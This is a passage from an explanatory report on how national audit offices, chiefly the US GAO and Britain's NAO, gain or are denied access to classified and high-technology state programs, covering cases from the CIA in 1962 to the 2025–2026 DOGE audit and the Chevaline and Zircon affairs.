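# How national audit offices scrutinize classified and high-technology state programs

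## What is a national audit office, and what does it do in a secret program?

A national audit office, known in the profession as a supreme audit institution, is a country's highest public auditor. It checks how the government spends money and runs its programs. It is independent of the departments it examines and usually reports to the legislature.

In the United States, the national audit office is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921 as the General Accounting Office and renamed in 2004. Its legal powers belong to its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single fifteen-year term. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is led by the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons. The NAO's reports go to Parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee (PAC) calls senior civil servants to answer for the findings. Neither office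 can fine or dismiss anyone, or halt a program.

National audit offices examine fighter jet and nuclear warhead programs as well as pensions and roads, and much of the paperwork on the jets and warheads is secret. If a government built advanced AI itself under similar secrecy, its audit office would be one of the few outside bodies with a legal claim to examine the program. How useful that claim is depends on what auditors look for and what officials let them see.

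### Financial audits and performance audits

GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards) defines a financial audit as an assessment of whether an organization has reported its finances fairly "in all material respects", meaning without errors big enough to mislead a reader. In Britain the auditor also checks that Parliament authorized the spending. A performance audit, which the British call a value-for-money study, examines whether a program runs economically, efficiently and effectively. Auditors may also test the program's internal controls, its compliance with laws and contracts, and the forecasts its managers rely on.

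A missile program can keep accurate financial records and still produce a missile that does not fly. Auditors need a performance audit to discover that failure.

GAO's categories have no separate heading for safety, but an audit can cover it when it is one of the program's goals, a legal requirement, or the purpose of a control. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* gives the example of an aviation safety inspection program. The auditor might count the inspections that staff completed, then measure the percentage by which safety problems fell in later ones. This is a way to learn whether the inspectorate works, but determining whether a particular wing will crack is a job for engineers.

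Auditors also examine how a government carries out a policy, rather than the policy itself, unless legislation requires otherwise. This follows the principles in the *Lima Declaration* (1977) and the *Mexico Declaration* (2007), both adopted by the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). An auditor may ask whether a new warhead is on schedule and whether its builders ran the tests they promised, but ministers and legislators decide whether the country should have the warhead.

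### How a performance audit runs

GAO is a convenient example because it publishes its procedure in some detail. It normally begins an audit because someone in Congress wants one. Its protocols for working with Congress give first priority to mandates, which are instructions in a statute, a resolution or a committee report, then to requests from congressional and committee leaders, and then to requests from individual members. GAO keeps a limited part of its resources for subjects that the Comptroller General chooses. This arrangement is awkward for secret programs, because a member who has never heard of a program cannot request an audit of it.

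GAO then notifies the agency by letter. According to the agency protocols of GAO (2019), the letter normally states the subject, the main questions, who asked for the work and, where possible, the sites auditors expect to visit. GAO expects an opening meeting within 14 days of requesting one. Before auditors visit a site, GAO sends their security clearance details.

Next the auditors decide which questions, years and parts of the program to cover. They read the program's laws, goals and budget, and look for the controls it depends on. If they think the evidence for a question will be unavailable, GAO's standards let them revise the question or find another way to answer it. This keeps them from promising an answer nobody can support, but in secret work it also means the hardest question may be dropped before any writing begins. As a partial safeguard, the standards require auditors to consider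 whether the missing evidence is itself a sign of weakness in the program and deserves a finding.

Auditors also need criteria for judging what they see. These can come from a law, a contract, a technical standard, or the program's own targets. GAO's *Requirements*, the standards on evidence and findings, lists four elements of a full finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Suppose a contract calls for forty test launches before production starts, and the program has carried out twenty-five. The criterion is forty launches, and the condition is twenty-five. The cause might be a test range that opened late, and the effect a greater chance that faults will surface after delivery. A written target like this makes the finding easy to draft. Without one, auditors may develop their own criteria, but they then have to persuade the agency that those criteria are fair, which is much harder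 when the field has no agreed standard for what "safe enough" means.

Auditors then do the fieldwork, in which they inspect things, read records and interview people. The evidence they gather must be "sufficient, appropriate". Sufficient means there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness is about quality, which GAO divides into relevance (whether the evidence bears on the question), validity (whether it represents what it is supposed to represent) and reliability (whether it holds up when someone checks it). A large amount of evidence does not make up for weakness in any of the three. Direct inspection generally provides better evidence than second-hand accounts, and a knowledgeable outsider with no stake in the program is generally a better source than its managers. Testimony is also stronger when it comes from people who can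 speak freely than from people who may be under intimidation. When auditors use figures that officials supply, they must find out what those officials did to make sure the figures were right.

Secrecy makes nearly all of these preferences harder to satisfy. A closed program has few knowledgeable outsiders, its staff risk their clearances if they talk to the wrong person, and most of the data comes from management. An audit can still meet the standard, but the auditors need to do more direct inspection and have more technical skill.

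After fieldwork, GAO holds an exit meeting to confirm the facts, then sends the agency a draft. The agency generally has between 7 and 30 days to comment. It must give a single position on the findings and explain any disagreement, and GAO prints the substance of the comments with its own assessment. If the draft contains classified or sensitive material, the agency also does a security review during this period and marks what needs protection. The agency therefore has a large say in which passages count as secret, but not in what the auditors conclude.

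GAO cannot order an agency to carry out its recommendations, but after the report the agency must state what it has done or plans to do about each one. GAO tracks progress in a public database, which omits recommendations that the agency deems classified or sensitive.

The current edition of these standards, which auditors call the Yellow Book, is GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024). It applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025, and its main changes concern how audit organizations manage the quality of their work.

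### The other watchdogs

Auditors are easy to confuse with several neighbors who have different powers.

An inspector general works inside a US agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general audit, investigate fraud and misconduct, and can subpoena documents from contractors, but they too can only recommend changes to how a program is run. Working inside an agency can limit their independence. At the Pentagon and a few other national security agencies, the head may stop an inspector general's inquiry on security grounds but must then explain the decision to Congress. GAO meets regularly with inspectors general to avoid duplicating work. When it audits the whole government's accounts, it relies on them and other auditors to audit those of individual agencies.

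A safety regulator sets or enforces safety requirements and employs technical inspectors to check them. It can also have the power to stop operations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can order a civil power reactor to shut down. Secret programs with similar hazards do not always have a regulator with that power. At US nuclear weapons sites, the Department of Energy largely regulates itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body, oversees the department and makes recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may reject.

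Test organizations find out whether a machine works. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full-rate production until they receive that report, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the results are bad.

Finally, legislative committees are the main users of audit reports. A congressional committee can compel witnesses and documents, and Congress as a whole can cut a program's money or attach conditions to it. The PAC can summon officials and publish recommendations, to which the government replies in writing, but it cannot order a department to act. The effect of an audit report therefore depends mostly on who acts on it, and few people can act on a secret report that reaches only a handful of legislators.

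### Why a clearance does not open the file

The United States sorts most national security information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do. Disclosure could cause damage to national security at the Confidential level, serious damage at Secret, and exceptionally grave damage at Top Secret. Britain also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official, the lowest, covers most routine government business.

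A clearance at a given level means that the government has investigated a person and judged them trustworthy enough for material at that level. To see a particular document, they must also have a need to know, which means that someone with authority over the information has decided they require it for their official work. In an audit, the person who decides this often works for the organization under audit. They can accept that an auditor is properly cleared and still dispute that the audit requires a particular file.

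Special access programs add another barrier. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Energy, can create one when they think the usual rules give too little protection. Only people named on a list get access, and the government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist. An auditor who has a Top Secret clearance but is not on the list cannot see the program's records, and may not know there is anything to ask for.

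Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons belongs to a separate category called Restricted Data, along with much of the information about producing nuclear material. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, while most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for access to Restricted Data.

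One option is to give a few auditors clearance to see everything. *Auditing Sensitive Government Bodies*, by Alharbi, a member of Saudi Arabia's state audit office, proposes special teams that would examine the confidential accounts under strict protocols and publish only aggregated results. This addresses the fear of leaks, but the legislature would have to take much of what the team reports on trust, because outsiders can check little from aggregate figures.

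### Unrestricted access, in principle and in practice

On paper, international principles give audit offices broad access to information. Section 10 of the Lima Declaration gives them access to all records on financial management and lets them request any information they consider necessary. The Mexico Declaration calls for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to whatever an office needs for its statutory duties. Neither text makes an exception for defense or intelligence. Under the Lima Declaration, spending kept out of the national budget is still subject to audit, and so are companies that the state dominates. Secrecy becomes a consideration only at publication, when the audit office is to weigh protected interests against the benefits of disclosure.

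The audit profession wrote these declarations itself, though, and no court enforces them. The UN General Assembly has encouraged, but not obliged, states to apply them. INTOSAI conceded in the Mexico text that no audit office met all of its detailed provisions. National law determines what auditors may see. In the United States, it lets GAO sue for records, with exceptions, while the rules vary considerably across Britain and the rest of Europe.

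Officials may resist giving auditors information even when the law allows access. *Access to and Disclosure of Information by Australian and New Zealand Auditors-General* (Australasian Council of Auditors-General, 2024) reports that no legislation in either country specifically excludes documents from auditors' reach, but officials still try to restrict access. They delay, give partial answers, treat compliance as optional, or deny that documents exist when the auditor knows they do. Some of them confuse access with disclosure, as if showing a document to an auditor meant publishing it. When the gap in evidence is serious, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that the evidence does not allow a conclusion, which at least lets legislators know that something is missing.

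INTOSAI's *Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions (SAIs)*, a 2022 handout, reports that 44% of audit offices have the access that the declarations promise, down from 70% in 2017. The figures come from the *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020* (2020), a survey by the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices around the world. In the same survey, 28% of offices reported only limited restrictions, and 18% considered their access largely or fully restricted.

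In the newer survey round, reported in IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023), 46% of 166 offices said they had full access. Despite this slight recovery, the average score for access fell by a further three points, because offices that used to get most of what they wanted dropped to limited access or none. IDI considered whether emergency laws during the pandemic were to blame, but found no clear difference between offices that had audited the pandemic response and those that had not. Access tended to be better in countries with impartial civil services. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*, a 2026 joint report with IDI, attributes 44% to the latest survey in one passage and 46% in another. The 2023 figure is 46%.

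The percentages need to be read with caution because offices grade themselves, the respondents change from one round to the next, and a tiny island's auditor counts as much as GAO. They also cover access to records of every kind, including those of hospitals, road builders and missile makers, so an office can report full access without ever having asked for warhead records. IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) scheduled the launch of the next global survey for 2026.

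## What secret information may American auditors see, and what happens when they are refused?

GAO has a broad legal right to see government records but a narrower power to enforce that right. Both come from title 31 of the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes. Three sections of that title matter most for secret programs.

Section 717 requires the Comptroller General to evaluate the results of a program or activity that the government carries out "under existing law" when either chamber of Congress orders an evaluation or a committee with jurisdiction asks for one. The Comptroller General can also begin an evaluation without a request.

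Section 716, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, obliges every agency to give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organization and financial transactions, and lets GAO inspect records to get it. The section has no general exception for classified material. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the head of the agency must, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff.

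Section 3524 of the U.S. Code, *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*, covers payments that an official accounts for with only a signed certificate. GAO may check whether the law authorized such a payment and whether the official made it. It can report the result only to the President or the head of the agency, but if a discrepancy remains unresolved, it may tell certain committees. The President can exempt payments for sensitive foreign intelligence, individually or by category, and the section does not cover the CIA's own certified spending. The House and Senate intelligence committees may review the payments that GAO cannot.

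### A right without a remedy

GAO can sue an agency that withholds a record, but section 716 bars a lawsuit in three situations. The first is when the record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when a statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO. The third covers records of internal deliberation or law enforcement that the government could keep from the public under the Freedom of Information Act. For these, the President or the White House budget director must personally certify that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, and explain fully why.

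Hinton (2001), a senior GAO official, told two House subcommittees in the testimony *Central Intelligence Agency* that these exceptions leave GAO's basic right of access intact. On that reading, an intelligence agency that withholds a record may be breaching its duty to GAO, but GAO cannot ask a court to enforce that duty. The same exceptions limit GAO's power to subpoena records from private companies, so a record is no easier to get when a contractor holds it.

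None of the exceptions depends on how highly an agency has classified a record. GAO could in principle sue for a Top Secret aircraft design, because it is not foreign intelligence, but may be unable to obtain a routine administrative file if it relates to a designated intelligence activity.

### How GAO left the CIA

GAO used to audit the CIA. After the National Security Act of 1947 established the agency, GAO examined its vouchered spending, which was documented with ordinary paperwork. In the late 1950s, GAO proposed also reviewing whether CIA programs were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but set conditions on what the auditors could see, which GAO accepted in October 1959.

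The arrangement lasted less than two years. In May 1961 the Comptroller General concluded that the CIA was not giving GAO enough information for a comprehensive review, and announced plans to stop. After GAO, the CIA and the committees concerned exchanged letters, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw if it could not get sufficient access. GAO ended all its CIA audits that year, including the financial ones.

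GAO could not yet sue for records when it withdrew; Congress gave it that power in 1980. But Congress also put little pressure on the CIA. The chairman could have demanded that the agency open its files, but he endorsed GAO's withdrawal instead.

By 2001 GAO was asking the CIA only for information relevant to audits of other agencies or of the whole government. Hinton sorted the CIA's responses into three kinds and gave examples.

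The CIA often cooperated fully when GAO wanted its opinion of a threat. For GAO's review of the State Department's anthrax vaccinations, the CIA arranged a meeting within two weeks and followed up in writing. During GAO's work on the Balkans, the CIA gave a GAO staff member access to regular intelligence reports.

At other times it gave restricted access. GAO staff could read some National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, but only at the CIA or another approved location, where they could take notes. For a review of equal employment and discipline, the CIA showed auditors its personnel regulations but withheld the files on individual cases. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave auditors full access to their own case files.

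The CIA has sometimes refused GAO's requests for information. When GAO reviewed intelligence estimates of missile threats, the CIA would not even discuss the general process for producing them. Officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate. In another review, GAO asked for basic information on the number and nature of classified computer systems across the government, and the CIA replied that this was a matter for the congressional bodies that oversee intelligence.

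Hinton told Congress that these refusals depended on whether the CIA thought a request implied oversight, not on the level of classification, since many GAO staff held the necessary clearances. This is GAO's account of its own dispute and should be read with some caution, but the examples support it. The CIA gave GAO a current assessment of biological weapons but refused to provide a count of computer systems, which is surely less sensitive.

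### The argument for exclusive oversight

The executive branch set out its legal case in 1988. GAO had begun studying how US agencies handled information about General Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, and what part it played in policy toward Panama. GAO requested intelligence and law enforcement files, as well as records of internal deliberation. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), officials met GAO to try to narrow the request, but GAO declined to narrow it.

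The National Security Council asked the Justice Department whether it had to cooperate. The department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988) concluded that the council did not have to, for two separate reasons.

The lawyers first argued that the words "under existing law" in section 717 covered programs that the government runs under statutes, but not powers that the President holds directly from the Constitution. They said that foreign policy was mostly a presidential power and that GAO had named no statutory program it wanted to evaluate. They conceded that a request about foreign aid or arms sales, which Congress regulates by statute, would raise a closer question.

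Their other, broader argument rested on a law Congress had passed in October 1980, which required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed. The lawyers read it as creating the only route by which Congress could obtain confidential intelligence information. They cited President Carter, who called the new system "comprehensive" when he signed the law, and senators who wanted to reduce the number of committees receiving intelligence reports from seven to two, which would lower the risk of leaks. On that reading, GAO could not obtain this information for Congress, and the law ended any authority GAO had held before.

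GAO never accepted this. In 1989 the Justice Department used similar arguments to keep the executive branch out of a review connected with the Iran/Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. GAO (1989) wrote back rejecting both the department's view of GAO's authority and the claim that its work would conflict with the intelligence committees'. In *Intelligence Reform*, his testimony as Comptroller General, Walker (2008) maintained that GAO's authority covers a wide range of intelligence activities, especially the ordinary management that spy agencies share with other organizations, such as hiring, buying and computer systems.

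The argument from section 717 has some force where a President is conducting diplomacy, but little where Congress has authorized and funded a weapons program by statute. The exclusivity argument is weaker than its influence suggests. The statements that the Justice Department quoted from the 1980 debates concern which committees the agencies had to brief, and none mentions GAO. In April 1980, Congress had also given GAO its power to sue, with an exception for foreign intelligence records. That exception would have had little point if GAO had no right to intelligence records, so the department's position implies that Congress abolished the right six months later without saying so.

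The practical worry behind it is more persuasive, because every additional reader of a secret adds some risk, and an auditor examining agents or interception methods would need to know a great deal. That is a good reason to limit audits of operations tightly, but a poor one for stopping auditors from counting an agency's computers.

No court settled the matter, and agencies applied the opinion to matters well beyond Panama. The FBI relied on it to refuse a review of its counterterrorism program, according to *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy. GAO had previously studied some of the subjects the FBI was now closing off. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, also adopted the Justice Department's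 view.

Walker thought this could also hinder GAO's regular audits of the government-wide security clearance process. The White House had suggested that ODNI might take over that process. GAO's legal authority would not change, but he expected it to get less access in practice if an intelligence agency was in charge.

### The 2010 compromise

Members of Congress tried several times to settle the question by statute. A Senate bill that Walker supported in 2008 would have reaffirmed GAO's authority over intelligence agencies. However, GAO could have audited covert actions or intelligence sources only if the intelligence committees or congressional leaders asked, and its staff would have worked on the agencies' premises. The bill did not pass.

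A House amendment to reaffirm GAO's authority got further, but the White House budget director threatened a veto in March 2010. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2024) recounts the threat and the reply from Gene Dodaro, then acting head of GAO, who said within days that neither the text nor the history of the 1980 law supported exclusive oversight. Congress settled on a compromise, codified in *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (U.S. Code, 2021), which requires the Director of National Intelligence to issue a directive on GAO's access in consultation with the Comptroller General. The Director, whose side had been refusing GAO, therefore makes the final decision on the terms.

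The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), which starts from a presumption of cooperation. Agencies should generally give cleared GAO staff any finished intelligence reports relevant to an audit, as well as information about government-wide programs. They may not refuse GAO categorically, or withhold something merely because the intelligence budget paid for it. Before refusing a request, they are supposed to look for another way to meet it, and if they still refuse, they must give written reasons.

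The directive makes large exceptions, however. Agencies generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it for an audit of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". These include collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and intelligence funding. GAO may never see information on sources, methods or covert action. The directive also gives GAO no authority to audit several confidential funds, including the CIA's certified spending.

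McClanahan, a lawyer whose firm specializes in national security and information law, goes too far in arguing that this leaves GAO with "basically nothing". FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) credits the directive with reviving GAO's role and cites its work on the intelligence agencies' contractor workforce, the subject of a 2014 Senate hearing. Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that GAO had also been able to examine facilities and contract management.

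But McClanahan gives a strong example of how the directive works in practice, drawn from the CIA's internal rules for when an intelligence committee itself asks GAO to obtain information. If the directive does not allow release to GAO, the CIA sends the information straight to the committee and leaves it out of its response to GAO. The committee then has the information but not the auditors' help with it, although, by McClanahan's account, more GAO employees hold clearances for the most sensitive intelligence than the two intelligence committees have staff. Dodaro was still asking Congress for help in 2020, and said that little had changed since the year before.

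ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 114 in April 2026 and carried a notice that all such policies were under review.

### An empty office at the NSA

By contrast, GAO once had staff permanently stationed at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, and they carried out audits and investigations there. According to FAS, Walker confirmed at the Senate hearing in February 2008 that GAO still had space at the agency. GAO had stopped using the space because nobody in Congress was sending it requests.

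The NSA guards some of the most sensitive secrets in the US government, yet it had auditors in its building, which complicates the idea that intelligence work is inherently too secret to audit. The problem in 2008 was a lack of requests for audits. Eleven days after the hearing, leaders of the House Intelligence Committee asked GAO to review security clearances in the intelligence agencies, which FAS called the first such assignment from an intelligence committee in six years.

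The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which has its own rules for dealing with GAO. Under Directive 114, a department's policies take priority except for national intelligence information about work funded wholly or partly by the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget. Two NSA files can therefore fall under different rules depending on which budget funded the work.

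The Defense Department's rules also give GAO staff access to its special access programs if they hold the right clearance, need access for a particular review and have approval from the officials who control the access list. No doctrine of exclusive oversight bars GAO from reviewing ordinary weapons programs.

Auditors may still not know that a program exists, but a few legislators do. The law requires the Defense Department to notify the defense committees before it starts a special access program, and then to wait 30 days. For the most sensitive programs, the Defense Secretary can waive the usual reports and inform only each committee's chair and senior minority-party member. That leaves few people who could request an audit, and they may not be able to tell their own staff why they want one.

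### Taking the government to court

When an agency withholds a record that none of the exceptions covers, GAO must take several steps before it can sue. It first sends the head of the agency a written demand stating its authority and its reason for wanting the record. The agency has 20 days to describe what it is withholding and why. If GAO still has not seen the record, it may report the refusal to the President, the budget director, the Attorney General, the agency and Congress. It must then wait another 20 days, during which the President or the budget director can block the suit with a certificate. If neither does, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish defiance of its order as contempt.

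In theory, the whole procedure can take as little as six weeks, but GAO has hardly used it, and the one major test went badly.

In 2001 two senior House Democrats asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy task force had met and what it had cost. Cheney's office refused to hand over most of the records, arguing that GAO had no authority over the Vice President's advice to the President. GAO sent its demand letter, filed its report and dropped its request for minutes and notes. The White House issued no certificate. In February 2002 GAO sued, the first time it had taken a federal official to court over access to records.

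Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. Anyone who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy. Bates found that Walker, as Comptroller General, had suffered no personal injury, and that any harm to Congress was too vague. He also noted that neither chamber had authorized the lawsuit and no committee had subpoenaed the documents. GAO did not appeal. The ruling did not change GAO's legal right of access, but other agencies could now see that a lawsuit to enforce it might fail before a judge considered the merits.

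Congress responded fifteen years later with a 2017 law that added a paragraph to section 716. It authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the records that GAO's work requires, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to treat this authorization as continuing until Congress repeals it. This addresses one of Bates's objections, because GAO can now show that Congress as a whole has approved such suits. GAO may still lack standing, however, because standing comes from the Constitution and Congress cannot create it merely by passing a law. The 2017 law also left all three exceptions in place, so it did not expand GAO's access to records at the CIA.

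### The DOGE audit

In 2025 and 2026, agencies refused GAO access even to unclassified information. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order in January 2025 and told agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to find out what DOGE's teams could access and whether agencies had protected the data. GAO examined these questions at six agencies from March 2025 to September 2026.

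GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four agencies acknowledged giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems. These systems handled contracts, grants, personnel and finances, and contained personal information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not tell GAO which systems their teams had used.

| Agency | Told GAO about system access | Told GAO about security controls |
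|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | In part | In part |
| Department of Education | In part | In part |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | In part | In part |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | In part | No |
| Small Business Administration | No | No |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No | No |

Some agencies gave GAO only part of the information it requested. According to GAO's *DOGE* summary, the Department of Education supplied signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that one member had undergone a background investigation in 2017, but would not confirm that the person had passed.

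*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the consumer bureau, the securities regulator and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The bureau also complained of an "undue burden". GAO replied that it had routinely obtained and protected this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits, including some at the same agencies. Neither litigation nor sensitivity alone is an exception that would stop GAO from suing.

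The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration objected on more fundamental grounds. Its general counsel told GAO that it had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member. The requesters were ranking members and other Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers at the time. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority.

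The objection has some basis in the text, since section 717 refers to a request from a committee, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the same section lets the Comptroller General evaluate a program without any request, and nothing in it bars a ranking member's letter from prompting that decision. Accepting the objection would also upset a long practice. Hinton testified in 2001 that almost 90 percent of GAO's staff time directly supported congressional requests, generally on behalf of committee chairs or ranking members. If the objection prevailed, the party that controls Congress could shield its own President's programs from GAO by not requesting evaluations.

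GAO could not determine how much access the teams had at any of the six agencies. It could not establish whether team members could view personal information or alter data, and it could not assure Congress that the agencies had applied the controls needed to secure the data. It found neither that the data was safe nor that anyone had misused it. In an earlier report, covered in August by Newhouse (2026) in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*, GAO also could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest.

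When GAO has the records, it can identify specific faults and recommend remedies. In April 2026 it reported that the Treasury's DOGE team had received broad access to three federal payment systems, and that incomplete security controls had led, in one case, to a team member failing to secure information properly. By September the Treasury bureau concerned had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

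At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO reviewed the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins from April 16 to July 25, 2025. A staff member had alleged that DOGE people entered the board's systems in March, before the period GAO reviewed, so the finding does not show whether the allegation is true. The board's inspector general was investigating it.

### Have defense auditors met the same refusals?

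There is no clear sign that GAO's defense audits met comparable refusals in 2025 or 2026. For its January 2026 review of the Pentagon's new missile-warning satellites, GAO obtained documents, visited sites and interviewed officials. It recommended that the Space Development Agency, which is buying the satellites, require contractors to report cost and software data and develop reliable cost estimates. Those recommendations concern information the agency needed to collect rather than information it refused to share.

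The closest parallel involves another watchdog, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress but does not audit programs. It put the price of Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, at $1.2 trillion. Pentagon officials criticized the figure as based on inaccurate information. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that the Golden Dome office had repeatedly refused to brief the budget office on its plans. David Mosher, who leads the budget office's national security work, said his staff had not managed to talk to anyone in the program. He also stressed that the budget office's assignment was to estimate the cost of carrying out the President's order, not the cost of any Pentagon plan.

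The congressional committees that write the budget were also still waiting in January for a full account of how the Pentagon would spend the $23 billion it already had for Golden Dome, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know how* (2026). They lacked a deployment schedule, performance measures and a final design, and could not oversee the program's spending for that fiscal year.

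GAO has stronger rights of access than the budget office, so the budget office's treatment over Golden Dome does not prove that GAO would be treated the same way. The lack of public complaints also does not prove that GAO's defense auditors have seen everything they wanted, because an account of a refusal in a secret program could be classified.

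## How do Britain and other countries let auditors into secret spending?

Britain's chief auditor has a right of access with fewer written exceptions than GAO's. But Parliament has no established way to learn about secret defense spending, and in one recent case the auditor did not know that there was information to request.

The Comptroller and Auditor General's (C&AG's) right of access comes from the National Audit Act 1983. Section 6 lets the C&AG carry out value-for-money studies of departments. Section 8 gives him access, at all reasonable times, to the documents he reasonably requires for that work, and lets him demand explanations from the people who hold them. The Act has no exemption for classified papers or intelligence, whereas US law stops the GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records.

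However, the Act bars the C&AG from questioning the merits of a policy. In a value-for-money study, he has a right only to documents that the body under examination holds or controls, so he may be unable to see a contractor's own files. The Act also gives him no procedure for enforcing this right, whereas GAO has one, though it is slow. If a department refuses him, he can complain to the PAC or say in his report that evidence is missing.

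Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) has more freedom than GAO to choose his subjects. He must consider suggestions from the Public Accounts Committee, but neither the committee nor a minister can order a study or stop one. GAO's office at the NSA stood empty because Congress was sending no requests, whereas the C&AG can start a study without one. He can also keep a secret finding out of print, because section 9 of the National Audit Act 1983 allows him to report his results to the House of Commons but does not require it. In Australia, by contrast, the Attorney-General can have passages removed from an audit report.

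### The intelligence agencies' accounts

GAO has not audited the CIA since 1962, but the C&AG audits all three of Britain's main intelligence agencies. MI5 deals mostly with threats at home, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. The three share a budget, the Single Intelligence Account. Under a long-standing arrangement, the auditors can see the agencies' records except for some details that would identify sources or expose particularly sensitive operations. The chair of the PAC receives the agencies' full accounts, and the public gets a short combined statement.

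This exclusion has the same purpose as the American rule that keeps sources and methods from GAO, but it is much narrower. It covers particular details, while the American directive also lets agencies withhold whole subjects. The British arrangement is good evidence that an outside auditor can work inside an intelligence agency, although outsiders cannot check how much the agencies withhold in practice.

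Parliament also has an Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines the agencies' spending as well as their policies. An act of 1994 created it, and another in 2013 strengthened its powers. Its members come from both Houses, and it publishes reports with the secret passages removed. Its remit does not cover nuclear weapons or special forces, for which Parliament has relied on private understandings with the Ministry of Defence.

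### Chevaline and the £250 million agreement

One of these understandings followed a row over Chevaline, a secret upgrade that Britain began in the early 1970s to get the warheads of its Polaris submarine missiles past the Soviet defenses around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments both paid for it out of the defense budget without telling Parliament. When ministers disclosed the project in January 1980, the cost had risen from an early estimate of £175 million to about £1 billion. Inflation explains much of the increase. In 1982 the Public Accounts Committee (PAC) complained that a project of this size had run for years without Parliament's knowledge.

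In 1982 Britain's Ministry of Defence agreed to report secret projects costing more than £250 million to the Public Accounts Committee. The committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) lists the agreement among several "poorly codified procedures" that the committee has built up over the years. As its source for the agreement, the report cites a Commons debate held five years later, on January 27, 1987, rather than a signed text.

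That debate arose from the affair over Zircon, a planned British satellite for intercepting communications. The journalist Duncan Campbell made a BBC television program about it and reported that it would cost about £500 million and that ministers had not told the Public Accounts Committee (PAC). The BBC withdrew the program, and the government obtained an injunction against Campbell. Some MPs then arranged to watch the film inside the Commons, but the Speaker stopped them, and the House debated his order on January 27.

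If Campbell was right, the agreement had failed within five years, and it took a journalist to discover this. The ministry decided which projects were secret, when their cost passed £250 million and how much to say about them. A threshold based on total cost also leaves room to argue about when an early-stage project counts. The Public Accounts Committee (PAC) had no independent list to check the ministry's against, so it could not tell whether a project was missing.

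Even if the ministry followed the agreement faithfully, it had to do very little for the Public Accounts Committee. According to the committee, neither this agreement nor the later ones provided for detailed, routine scrutiny or settled what would happen to anything the committee wrote in response.

### The Afghan data breach

The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) describes what followed a data leak in February 2022. A defense official had emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry without realizing how much it contained. The spreadsheet held details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to resettle in Britain under schemes for people who had worked for or with the British government.

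The ministry learned of the breach in August 2023, when someone posted the details of ten people on Facebook. It asked the High Court for an injunction to keep the breach out of the news. On September 1 the court went further and granted a super-injunction, which also prohibited anyone from disclosing that the injunction existed. It stayed in force until July 15, 2025. Meanwhile, the government set up a secret resettlement scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people it thought the breach had put at the highest risk.

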